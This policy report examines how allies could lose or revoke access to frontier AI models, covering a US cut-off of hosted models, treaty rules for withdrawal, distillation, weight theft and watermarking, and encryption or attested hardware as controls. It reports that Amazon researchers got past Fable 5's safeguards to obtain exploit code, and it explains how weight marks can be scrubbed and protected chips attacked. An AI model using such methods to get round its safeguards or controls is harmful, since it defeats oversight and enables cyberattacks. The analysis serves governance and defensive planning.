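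## How quickly can access to a model hosted abroad be withdrawn?

A country that relies on a model hosted abroad loses access as soon as the owner closes its account. It has no stock to draw on, whereas Iran could strip old F-14s for parts. In June 2026 the United States government barred every foreign user from two leading American models, and the company that hosted them switched them off within hours.

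### The June cut-off

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including automated filters that block requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use its models to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems.

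Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday. Lutnick told the company it needed a licence before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

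Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. A peer quoted in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) told the House of Lords that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept working.

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the ban, but David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave one publicly. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work.

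Anthropic confirmed that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. But *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic was defending its own product, though it also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre later found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

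The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the company had any warning. Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who gave Axios a similar account. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Either way, its foreign customers had no warning, and they could lose access without doing anything wrong. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 because of a flaw in the safeguards of Fable 5, which they may never have used.

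### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick relied on an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, identifies two legal grounds for Lutnick's letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners worldwide.

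It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, because the weights never leave the owner's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked it.

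The government's best reply is that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can likewise partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner that version as an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the government has a plausible case that some individual answers are controlled technology, such as those that help build cyberattack tools. That would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers.

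These doubts did little to help users abroad, because Anthropic faced penalties for disobeying and complied before contesting the controls. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. Export controls are hard to challenge in court because Congress has exempted most decisions about them from the law people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies.

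Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, so a ban on every foreign user needed agreement from fewer agencies than a licence for one shipment.

### Who counted as a "trusted partner"

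Three days after the cut-off, G7 leaders met at Evian in France. Several delegations raised wider access to American models with Lutnick during the opening dinner, according to The Jerusalem Post. Diplomats described a plan for "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies. The allies had a practical interest in access because Anthropic had already given Mythos to health, communications, power and water organisations in more than 15 countries. These organisations used it to look for flaws in their own systems.

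On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Anthropic described the listed organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer at a listed American power company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a power company in France could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

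The government lifted the remaining controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users worldwide had it back the next day, almost 19 days after losing it. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5, since Anthropic was still negotiating their access on 30 June.

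OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the White House called participation voluntary when the government went on to vet both companies' partner lists, but people familiar with the arrangement disagreed.

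### Britain's testers lose access

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Developers take part voluntarily. When Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April, the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute also tested Fable 5 before its launch in June.

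Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* calls this a first for a major model. The reason, Politico reported on 24 September, was that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

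This makes some sense, because a government that learns of a flaw in its own networks would want to repair it before anyone else knows. But the official also described the hold as the policy for "every new frontier model", and that policy must have been recent, because the institute had tested Fable 5 only a few months earlier. Britain had done nothing in between to become less trustworthy.

By 11 October the White House had reversed its decision, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher describes the original decision as an order to the companies, while Stan and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describe it as a request.

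The distinction between a licence requirement and a request matters less to users than to lawyers. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that had lost two models for almost three weeks would find a request hard to refuse. A request is in one way worse for the affected country, because there is no licence requirement for a court to strike down. Britain recovered its access through a minister's contacts in Washington, which a smaller ally might not have.

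### How the allies reacted

Allied governments mostly responded by asking for more access. EU institutions had openly demanded Mythos, according to Stanciuc. The European Union's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 in the autumn, though by then Anthropic had a newer version. Before NATO's July summit, European members were pressing Washington for the models while building AI for their own armed forces.

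British ministers stressed their country's own capacity. Four days after the June cut-off, a minister told the Lords that Britain was investing £1.6 billion in "sovereign" AI, with £500 million going directly to British AI firms and £1.1 billion to a hardware plan. This is small compared with the cost of training frontier models. The Next Web reported that by September, British officials feared American AI companies were turning protectionist. Narayan's government continued to seek access to American models while preparing tighter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches.

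The most concrete European move is the launch of the EFAI laboratory in December. The June cut-off strengthened the argument for it, but Europeans had wanted their own AI companies for years, so crediting Lutnick with the laboratory would overstate his role.

Chinese models are a quicker substitute. They are cheaper and close to the frontier, and War on the Rocks argues that every unpredictable pause in American access pushes governments and companies towards them. In Anthropic's own tests, Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the task that had alarmed Washington, which supports part of this argument. A country that downloads a Chinese model's weights has a copy that no foreign government can switch off. But the best American models were still ahead on the hardest work, and a government worried about Chinese spying may not want Chinese software in its power grid.

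Critics at home and abroad objected more to how the US government cut off access than to the idea of controlling it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the policy's volatility concerning and denies that it improved security. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop.

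### No published rules for allies

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that asked agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release. It also asked agencies to work with developers on choosing trusted partners for early access. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. In mid-October it was still unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

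No public framework for allies had followed by early December, so allies could not look up what would lose them access to the next Mythos. In November BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access, but it covers advanced chips and servers in third countries and does not specify which allies may use American models. The San Francisco Declaration, dated the same day, has no reported procedure for withdrawing access either.

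### What rules for hosted access would need

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and who could restore access, by what criteria and how soon. An alliance could turn these questions into treaty requirements that a host government must meet before or soon after it cuts off a partner.

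#### Grounds

A host needs to be able to act both when a model turns out to be dangerous no matter who uses it, as Washington believed of Fable 5, and when a particular member misuses a model. The treaty should list grounds for each case, because a ban on all foreigners makes sense only when the model is dangerous, and even then only if the danger comes from foreigners.

A starting point would be the four criteria Anthropic has proposed for judging how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would have scored low on the first criterion. Outside testers should do the scoring, since the supplier will want a low score and a rival supplier, or a government that dislikes the company, may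 want a high one.

The rules need to list loss of democracy as a separate ground for withdrawing access, and evidence of it builds up over months. A host that finds signs of political prisoners in a partner country's usage logs can cut off the police at once, but it has time to consult before cutting off the whole country.

#### Notice

Advance notice is sometimes a bad idea, because a government that knows it will lose a model in 30 days can use that time to collect answers for distillation or search its rivals' software for flaws. The host should therefore be able to freeze access immediately in an emergency, as long as it gives written reasons within, say, 72 hours and the freeze lapses after 14 days unless a panel of the other members confirms it. The 14-day limit is shorter than the 30 days that might suit a frozen chip shipment, because users notice the loss of a working tool sooner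 than the delay of a new one.

A 14-day limit would have forced a decision on Fable 5 by 26 June, four days before the actual one. The allies would have gained more from the written reasons than from the earlier decision. The rule would also have to cover informal requests. A government that asks a company to withhold a model from a partner should have to tell the partner in writing. Otherwise, hosts will make informal requests instead of sending letters.

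#### Graded steps

Anthropic solved the June problem with a new filter, a narrower measure than a ban. When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Training the filter and agreeing on it took over two weeks, but a host could prepare a cruder version in advance, for example by sending all cybersecurity requests to an older model.

Hosts also need to know which member each account belongs to. Anthropic couldn't identify foreigners because it had never needed to record each user's nationality. If an alliance assigned every government account to a member state when it was opened, a host could block Corvia's interior ministry without cutting off anyone else. Companies that reach the model through other firms' software are harder to trace. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns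 that internal tools, automated agents and sales platforms may call a restricted model without their users knowing.

The steps might look like this, with illustrative time limits:

| Step | Suitable grounds | Notice | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block certain kinds of request | A flaw in the safeguards | None; reasons in 72 hours | All other uses |
| Block named agencies | Abuse shown by logs, or a refused audit | None; hearing in 14 days | Hospitals, utilities, universities |
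| Move the whole country to an older model | Stolen accounts, or a panel's finding of democratic decline | None for theft; 30 days otherwise | The older model |
| End all access | Expulsion, or an attack on another member | None for armed attack; 90 days otherwise | Protected services, until they have switched |

#### Continuity

The power and water companies that used Mythos to look for flaws could manage two weeks without it, though attackers might find the flaws first. A hospital that relies on a hosted model to sort emergency patients could not safely go that long without it. An alliance should ask members to register such services in advance, and hosts should promise to keep an older model running for them during any dispute.

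Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every tool that depends on a restricted model and choose a replacement for each. Software that automatically switches to the newest model is especially risky, because the newest model is the most likely to be banned. Hospitals and grid operators could test an older model or a second supplier every few months, much as they test their backup generators.

To stop a government from sending police requests through a hospital's account, the host can limit each protected account to the volume and kinds of request that are normal for its registered service. This doesn't require anyone to read patients' records.

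#### Review

Someone other than the host should decide whether a cut-off was justified. A panel of judges and technical experts from several members could see the evidence in secret, hear the excluded state and rule within the 14 days. The panel could not make the host's engineers turn the model back on, but it could order compensation, and it would give the excluded government a finding to show the other members, which Britain lacked in September.

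Washington would probably resist even this. The June executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, and when a member of Congress asked Kessler about writing rules in advance, he replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A host that fears being bound by limits may also share less. The allies' best argument is that hospitals, banks and armies will not rely on a model that can be withdrawn suddenly, so a supplier that wants them as customers has its own reason to accept limits.

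## What can be taken back once model weights have been copied?

The US Commerce Department could cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5 in June because the weights never left Anthropic's servers. If Anthropic had already given an allied government a copy, the department's letter would have stopped new deliveries, but the ally could have kept using its copy. An alliance can't recall unprotected weights, which the holder can read and run freely. (Encrypted weights that run only on certain chips are a separate case.) The alliance can still withhold things that make the copy useful.

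### Copying and deletion

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit line, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, carries 10 billion bits a second, so it can copy the model in about 13 minutes. The Chinese company Z.ai designed its next flagship model with roughly 3 trillion weights, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Copying that model would take 40 minutes. Engineers can often store each weight in half a byte with little loss of accuracy, which halves both times.

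A member that expects expulsion needs very little warning to keep a copy of the weights, and it may need none, because a competent IT department would have backed them up the day they arrived.

A treaty can require an expelled member to delete the weights and certify the deletion in writing. Inspectors could check the logs for signs of copying and watch technicians wipe the registered drives. But they can search only the places they know about, and a drive in a safe uses no power and sends no signals. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so inspectors can't detect a copy by finding some of the original missing, as they can with stolen uranium.

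Facebook relied on certificates of destruction after Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, obtained data on tens of millions of its users. The consultancy certified that it had destroyed the data, but in 2018 The New York Times reported that copies still existed and that its journalists had seen some of the raw data.

A certificate of deletion is still worth requiring. A government that has signed one can't openly offer the model to its hospitals and companies, and every official who uses it in secret is a possible whistleblower. The certificate does less to restrain a small unit in an interior ministry, the user an alliance would worry about most.

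### What else an expelled member keeps

Members that receive weights will usually fine-tune them, which means training the model further on their own material, such as military manuals or court records. The fine-tuned model is a new file with different numbers, so a search for exact copies would miss it. A deletion clause therefore has to name fine-tuned versions. Members will resist this, because their own officials supplied the added training material.

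A member can also use distillation to train a separate model on the shared model's answers. American officials believe that Chinese companies have done this on a large scale without having the weights. In September US agencies accused six of these companies of extracting abilities from American models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on such extraction. Congress has political reasons to credit American models, but there is also some evidence from the Chinese side. A person familiar with Z.ai's plans told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay the company's flagship model.

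Those safeguards against distillation protect only hosted models, so an alliance gives them up when it shares weights. A member with the weights can generate billions of answers that nobody else sees. It can also read the probability that the model gives to every possible next word, which teaches a new model more than the finished text does.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) conclude in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that research insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across so many people and places. They identify 44 ways an attacker could get them. Some of the protective measures affect remote work, travel and communication, and some might need government support and years of preparation. Researchers from nine countries who expect to go home at the end of a posting would find them hard to accept. Expelling a member doesn't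 remove what its staff already know, as Britain showed when it built a bomb with what its scientists remembered. An alliance can limit the loss beforehand by teaching a member's staff to run the model but not to train one.

### More holders, more chances of theft

Every extra copy is another target for thieves. Suppose nine members each hold the weights, and each has a 5% chance of having them stolen in any year. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. Over three years it reaches 75%, compared with 14% for a single holder. To bring the alliance's yearly risk down to 5%, each member would have to cut its own to about 0.57%.

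In practice, the members' risks are not independent. If all nine ran the same faulty software, thefts would tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one would be lower than 37%. But thieves also look for the weakest target. If eight members each had a 1% risk and the ninth had 20%, the chance of at least one theft would be 26%, compared with under 8% without the ninth member.

The 5% is an assumption, but the latest evidence doesn't make it look high. A 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced a five-level security scale and described 38 distinct ways to steal weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose head co-wrote the report. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers,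 Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) places both companies at or just below level three on RAND's scale, too low to keep out a capable state. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, told The Guardian much the same in October, according to Butcher.

Contractors and partners create more ways for outsiders to gain access. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its restricted release began. Using a hosted model is much less than copying its weights, but the company had failed to control access even with one set of servers.

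A defence ministry might protect weights better than a company does, since it can keep them on a network with no connection to the internet. That protection could weaken after expulsion, because the alliance would lose its right to inspect the former member's security. The former member would still have its copy, which a third country could steal.

### Marking each copy

A supplier could mark each member's copy so that a leaked file can be traced to that member. Film studios have done this with preview copies for awards voters. In 2004 the marks on pirated films led investigators to Carmine Caridi, an actor and member of the academy that awards the Oscars, which expelled him.

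One way to trace a leaked copy to a member is to change the last digits of selected weights in a secret pattern that differs for each member. A model with a trillion weights has plenty of room for such patterns, and the changes are too small to affect its answers. But retraining the model or rounding its weights to save space can erase the pattern. Two members can also compare their copies and scramble the digits that differ. Cryptographers have designed codes that survive such comparisons, but only up to a set number of colluding members.

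Another method is to train each copy to give an odd reply to a few secret questions. Investigators can then ask a suspicious online service these questions without seeing its weights. If an unmarked model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each odd reply, and the questions are unrelated, the chance of three matches is about one in a billion. These marks tend to survive light retraining, but heavy retraining may remove them, and a distilled model may never acquire them.

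Secret marks in each member's copy of the weights help only if a leaked copy surfaces somewhere. If a government runs a stolen model on a closed network, outsiders can't ask it the secret questions that would reveal the mark. A mark also can't show whether a member sold its weights or lost them to hackers. If only the supplier knows the marks, it could leak a file and blame an ally, so an independent body should apply them and keep the records. Marks make no difference when a member leaves the alliance and openly keeps its copy.

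### How fast an old copy falls behind

A copied model stops improving while others improve, so the advantage it gives its holder shrinks. One way to measure this is by how long it takes until outsiders can download an equally good model for free. Several researchers track how far open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights, trail closed models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached an open-weight model's score on a broad index of AI abilities. The research group Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), look only at cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

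| What was compared | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best available at the time | 4 months |
| Cyber, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |
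| Cyber, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | 4–7 months |

Suppose a member had copied Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the day it came out, and the alliance had expelled that member the next day. The member would still have had one of the best models in the world, but its advantage over freely available models would have lasted at most 148 days. On 4 November, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on the index that Raschka uses and is free to download.

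If an alliance shares models before their public release, the advantage lasts longer. A model six months ahead of anything on sale would stay ahead of free models for about ten months in general ability and a little over a year in cyber operations. Raschka points out that the companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

These lags could also grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months, as the United States restricts chips and American companies block distillation. If Chinese companies slow down, any copy of an American model, including one kept by a former ally, will keep its advantage over free models for longer.

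### Why an old copy stays dangerous

Falling behind matters most to a holder of copied weights that competes with others who have newer models. It matters less to a government that wants to read its critics' messages, because a model that could sort a million intercepted emails in June can still do so in December, and the journalists who wrote them have no better defence than before.

Old models can also attack new software. Developers of open-source software often publish corrected code before the update reaches users, and comparing it with the old code shows where the flaw was. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, on six Firefox releases, according to a report listed on 29 October in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. An old model doesn't need to have seen the software in training, because its user can give it each new fix. The alliance's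 newer models may find flaws sooner, but that protects only people who install the fixes in time.

The supplier can't limit what a copy will do, either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or hazardous biology tasks it was given. Weights trained to refuse such requests give more protection at first, but a holder can retrain them to comply.

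Taking back copied weights may matter little if anyone can download a similar model. Uren (2026) argues along these lines in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, saying that governments can no longer limit strong cyber abilities to well-behaved users. He is probably right about models that free ones have already matched, since an expelled member's copy then adds little to the existing danger. The copy matters more in the months before a free equivalent appears, and more still if the alliance trained the model on secret military material, because such a model may never have a free equivalent.

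### What the alliance can still withhold

Chips are the most valuable thing an alliance can withhold. On 19 November 2026 a US rule took effect that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres, anywhere in the world, that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, counted across linked data centres. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022, whereas companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

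Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt them. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could stretch to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, and that Z.ai's delayed model could slip into 2027. These unnamed people made their forecasts a week after the rule began, so nobody yet knows its real effect. Even if they are correct, Moonshot would still release models, but later.

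A chip ban would mainly stop an expelled member from training a successor to the model it copied, or from giving its whole army and civil service use of that model. It would do far less to stop use on a smaller scale. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of a single server with eight large AI chips. If that server reads 20,000 words a second and the average message has 100 words, it could read about 17 million messages a day. A government probably already owns enough hardware for that, and could seize or smuggle it if not.

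Withholding security fixes is riskier. An alliance whose models find flaws in common software can warn its members first and make a former member wait. But that country's hospitals run the same software as its secret police, and a criminal who breaks into the hospitals may get into an ally's network the same way. The alliance can more safely withhold repairs to the model's own supporting software and help from the engineers who know it. Losing these hurts a newcomer more than a country whose staff have run the model for two years.

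Trade penalties remain available, though sanctions have a poor record, as described earlier. Legal claims are harder, because courts in one country generally can't try another country's government for its official acts, and an arbitration panel can award damages but can't collect them. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule also deleted the American export-control category for model weights, created in January 2025. An alliance that wants to stop a former member from passing weights to a third country should therefore write into its own treaty a ban that outlasts membership. Companies are easier to reach, because courts in the remaining member states could bar products made with an unauthorised copy from their markets.

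The alliance can keep money it already holds without going to court. Each member could pay a deposit before receiving weights and lose it for keeping or passing on a copy after expulsion. MacAskill's plan for a joint project also gives members a share of the profits, and a treaty could make them forfeit that share on the same grounds. A government facing its own downfall might accept both losses, so these penalties would protect better against a careless or greedy member than against a would-be dictator.

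## Could encryption and hardware make shared weights revocable?

An expelled member can keep using unencrypted model weights indefinitely. If the weights are encrypted, it also needs a key, which its former partners may be able to withhold. Engineers have designed several systems that work this way, and others that disable the chips or keep the weights in a jointly run building. Some of the components are already on sale. None of the designs would reliably stop a government that owns the building where the chips are kept and has time to take them apart.

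### Weights that run only on protected chips

Encryption ordinarily protects a file only while it is stored. To run an encrypted model, a computer has to decrypt the weights, and its owner can then copy them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the software inside a protected part of the chip that the owner can't read. Nvidia's recent AI chips support it, as do server processors from Intel and AMD.

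Suppose that Arden, the host country in the invented alliance, gives Brisia's navy an encrypted copy instead of a plain one. The process would run like this:

1. Arden encrypts the weights and sends Brisia the file, which Brisia can back up as often as it likes.
2. Brisia switches on a server with protected chips. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software that has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
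3. Arden's key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches software Arden has approved. Engineers call this attestation.
4. If both checks succeed, Arden sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected part of that server can read.
5. The chips decrypt the weights in protected memory. Brisia's sailors send questions and receive answers, but they never see the weights.

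The approved software matters as much as the chip, because if it had a command for saving the weights to a drive, Brisia could use it. The encryption must also stop Brisia from learning about the weights by experiment. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), which describes a prototype for small devices outside data centres, explains that a holder could otherwise flip single bits in the encrypted file and watch how the model's answers changed. Its design uses encryption that detects any alteration.

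Arden revokes access by refusing the next request for a key. But a server that is already running has the key in memory and would keep working until somebody restarted it.

#### Products and slowdowns

Confidential computing for AI is an ordinary commercial product. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud has documentation for protected virtual machines with Nvidia's H100 chips. Since 2025 Google has also offered its Gemini models on servers in customers' own buildings, with Nvidia's protected mode guarding the weights. This is close to what Arden would need, although the customers are companies and agencies that Google trusts enough to sell to. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a prototype that adds its own attestation to a protected H200 server and reports no further slowdown as a result.

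The protection slows chips only a little when engineers set it up well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Running a model took about 1–3% longer with it on, and a model with 229 billion weights, spread over four B200 chips, slowed by about 1.5%. Badly configured software ran 30–40% slower, mostly because instructions had to cross an encrypted channel to the chip one at a time. Training on eight chips was 10–13% slower because the chips constantly exchange data, which has to be encrypted. That slowdown would add very roughly $100 million to the cost of a $1 billion training run.

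Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and they tested speed but not security. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and Copik of ETH Zurich found a somewhat larger slowdown of 4–8% on the older H100, though the slowdown shrank as the chip handled more requests at once. Neither slowdown is large enough to deter a navy from using the technology.

Scale used to be a more serious obstacle. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) wrote in April that Nvidia's protected mode didn't yet work across several AI chips. Asad and Grunseid's June tests covered eight linked chips, enough to run a trillion-weight model. The tests didn't measure traffic between servers, and training a frontier model would require an enormous amount of it.

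### When the suspect owns the building

Researchers have broken protected hardware many times. Ansari lists a series of successful attacks on an earlier Intel design, and university teams have since extracted secrets from newer processors by attaching equipment to machines in their own laboratories. Intel and AMD do not promise to prevent physical attacks of this kind.

That limit is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company, because the cloud company guards its buildings and would lose its business if it attacked its customers. An expelled government has the machine on its own premises, specialists to attack it, no inspectors and nothing left to lose by trying. It could also start working on the attack years before its expulsion, using spare chips of the same type.

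A state trying to extract shared weights would need to succeed only once. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that breaking the rules on training would take many compromised chips, while extracting a powerful model might take only one. This makes random checks much less useful against extraction. If inspectors examined one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 tampered chips (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), but only a 0.1% chance of finding a single tampered chip.

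Better enclosures may help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. If someone opened the case, sensors would erase the secrets inside or permanently disable the chip. Ansari quotes the designers as saying that high physical security "could take several years", and considers the idea to be still at the research stage.

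Ansari also argues that governments should aim for tamper-evident hardware, which shows that somebody has interfered with it, because no hardware is tamper-proof against a state. International nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. This standard suits a treaty that limits training, since other states still have months to react to a broken seal. It works badly for model weights, because the ally may already have an unencrypted copy by the time an inspector sees the broken seal.

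Protected chips don't prevent distillation either, though Arden's approved software could cap the number of answers and hide the probabilities behind them.

Locking shared weights with encryption and hardware is safer than sharing them unprotected, even if the lock can be broken. A government with unprotected weights can use them the day it is expelled, but one with a locked copy has to break the lock in a secret laboratory project that may fail or leak. Nobody has published a good estimate of how long such a project would take, so an alliance should send locked copies only to states it would trust with unprotected weights for at least a few years.

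### Keys that expire

Arden could make its approved software erase the decryption key after, say, 30 days unless Arden renews it. Arden could then revoke Brisia's copy by not renewing the key. Revocation wouldn't require a working connection to the server, so Brisia couldn't prevent it by taking the server offline.

Film studios have for years sent cinemas encrypted files, followed by a key that works only on a named projection system between certain dates. The EU's Galileo keys follow the same principle. No government is publicly known to have shared frontier model weights on such terms, though the component technologies exist.

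The obvious attack is to set back the clock, which Brisia can do if the software takes the date from the server. It might also save the state of a running machine and restore it later to restart the 30 days. The protected part of the chip therefore needs its own clock or a counter that can only go up. A counter can measure work instead of time, so that the key expires after a certain number of answers.

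With a 30-day key, revocation takes at most 30 days, and 15 on average if the decision falls at a random point in the term. But on the last day of the term, Brisia has only a few hours of guaranteed use left. Arden can fix this by issuing a fresh 30-day key every week. Brisia then always has between 23 and 30 days of guaranteed use, and Arden still never waits more than 30 days for a revocation to take effect.

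### Splitting the key among members

So far, Arden alone decides whether to renew. Threshold key sharing divides that power by splitting the decryption key so that a set number of members must combine their parts to use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

A small example shows how it works. Let the secret key be the number 7, and suppose any two of three members should be able to recover it. The dealer picks a random multiplier, here 3, and writes

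f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 13)

"Modulo 13" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 13. Arden's share is 10, because f(1) = 10. Brisia's is 0, the remainder of f(2) = 13, and Corvia's is 3, the remainder of f(3) = 16.

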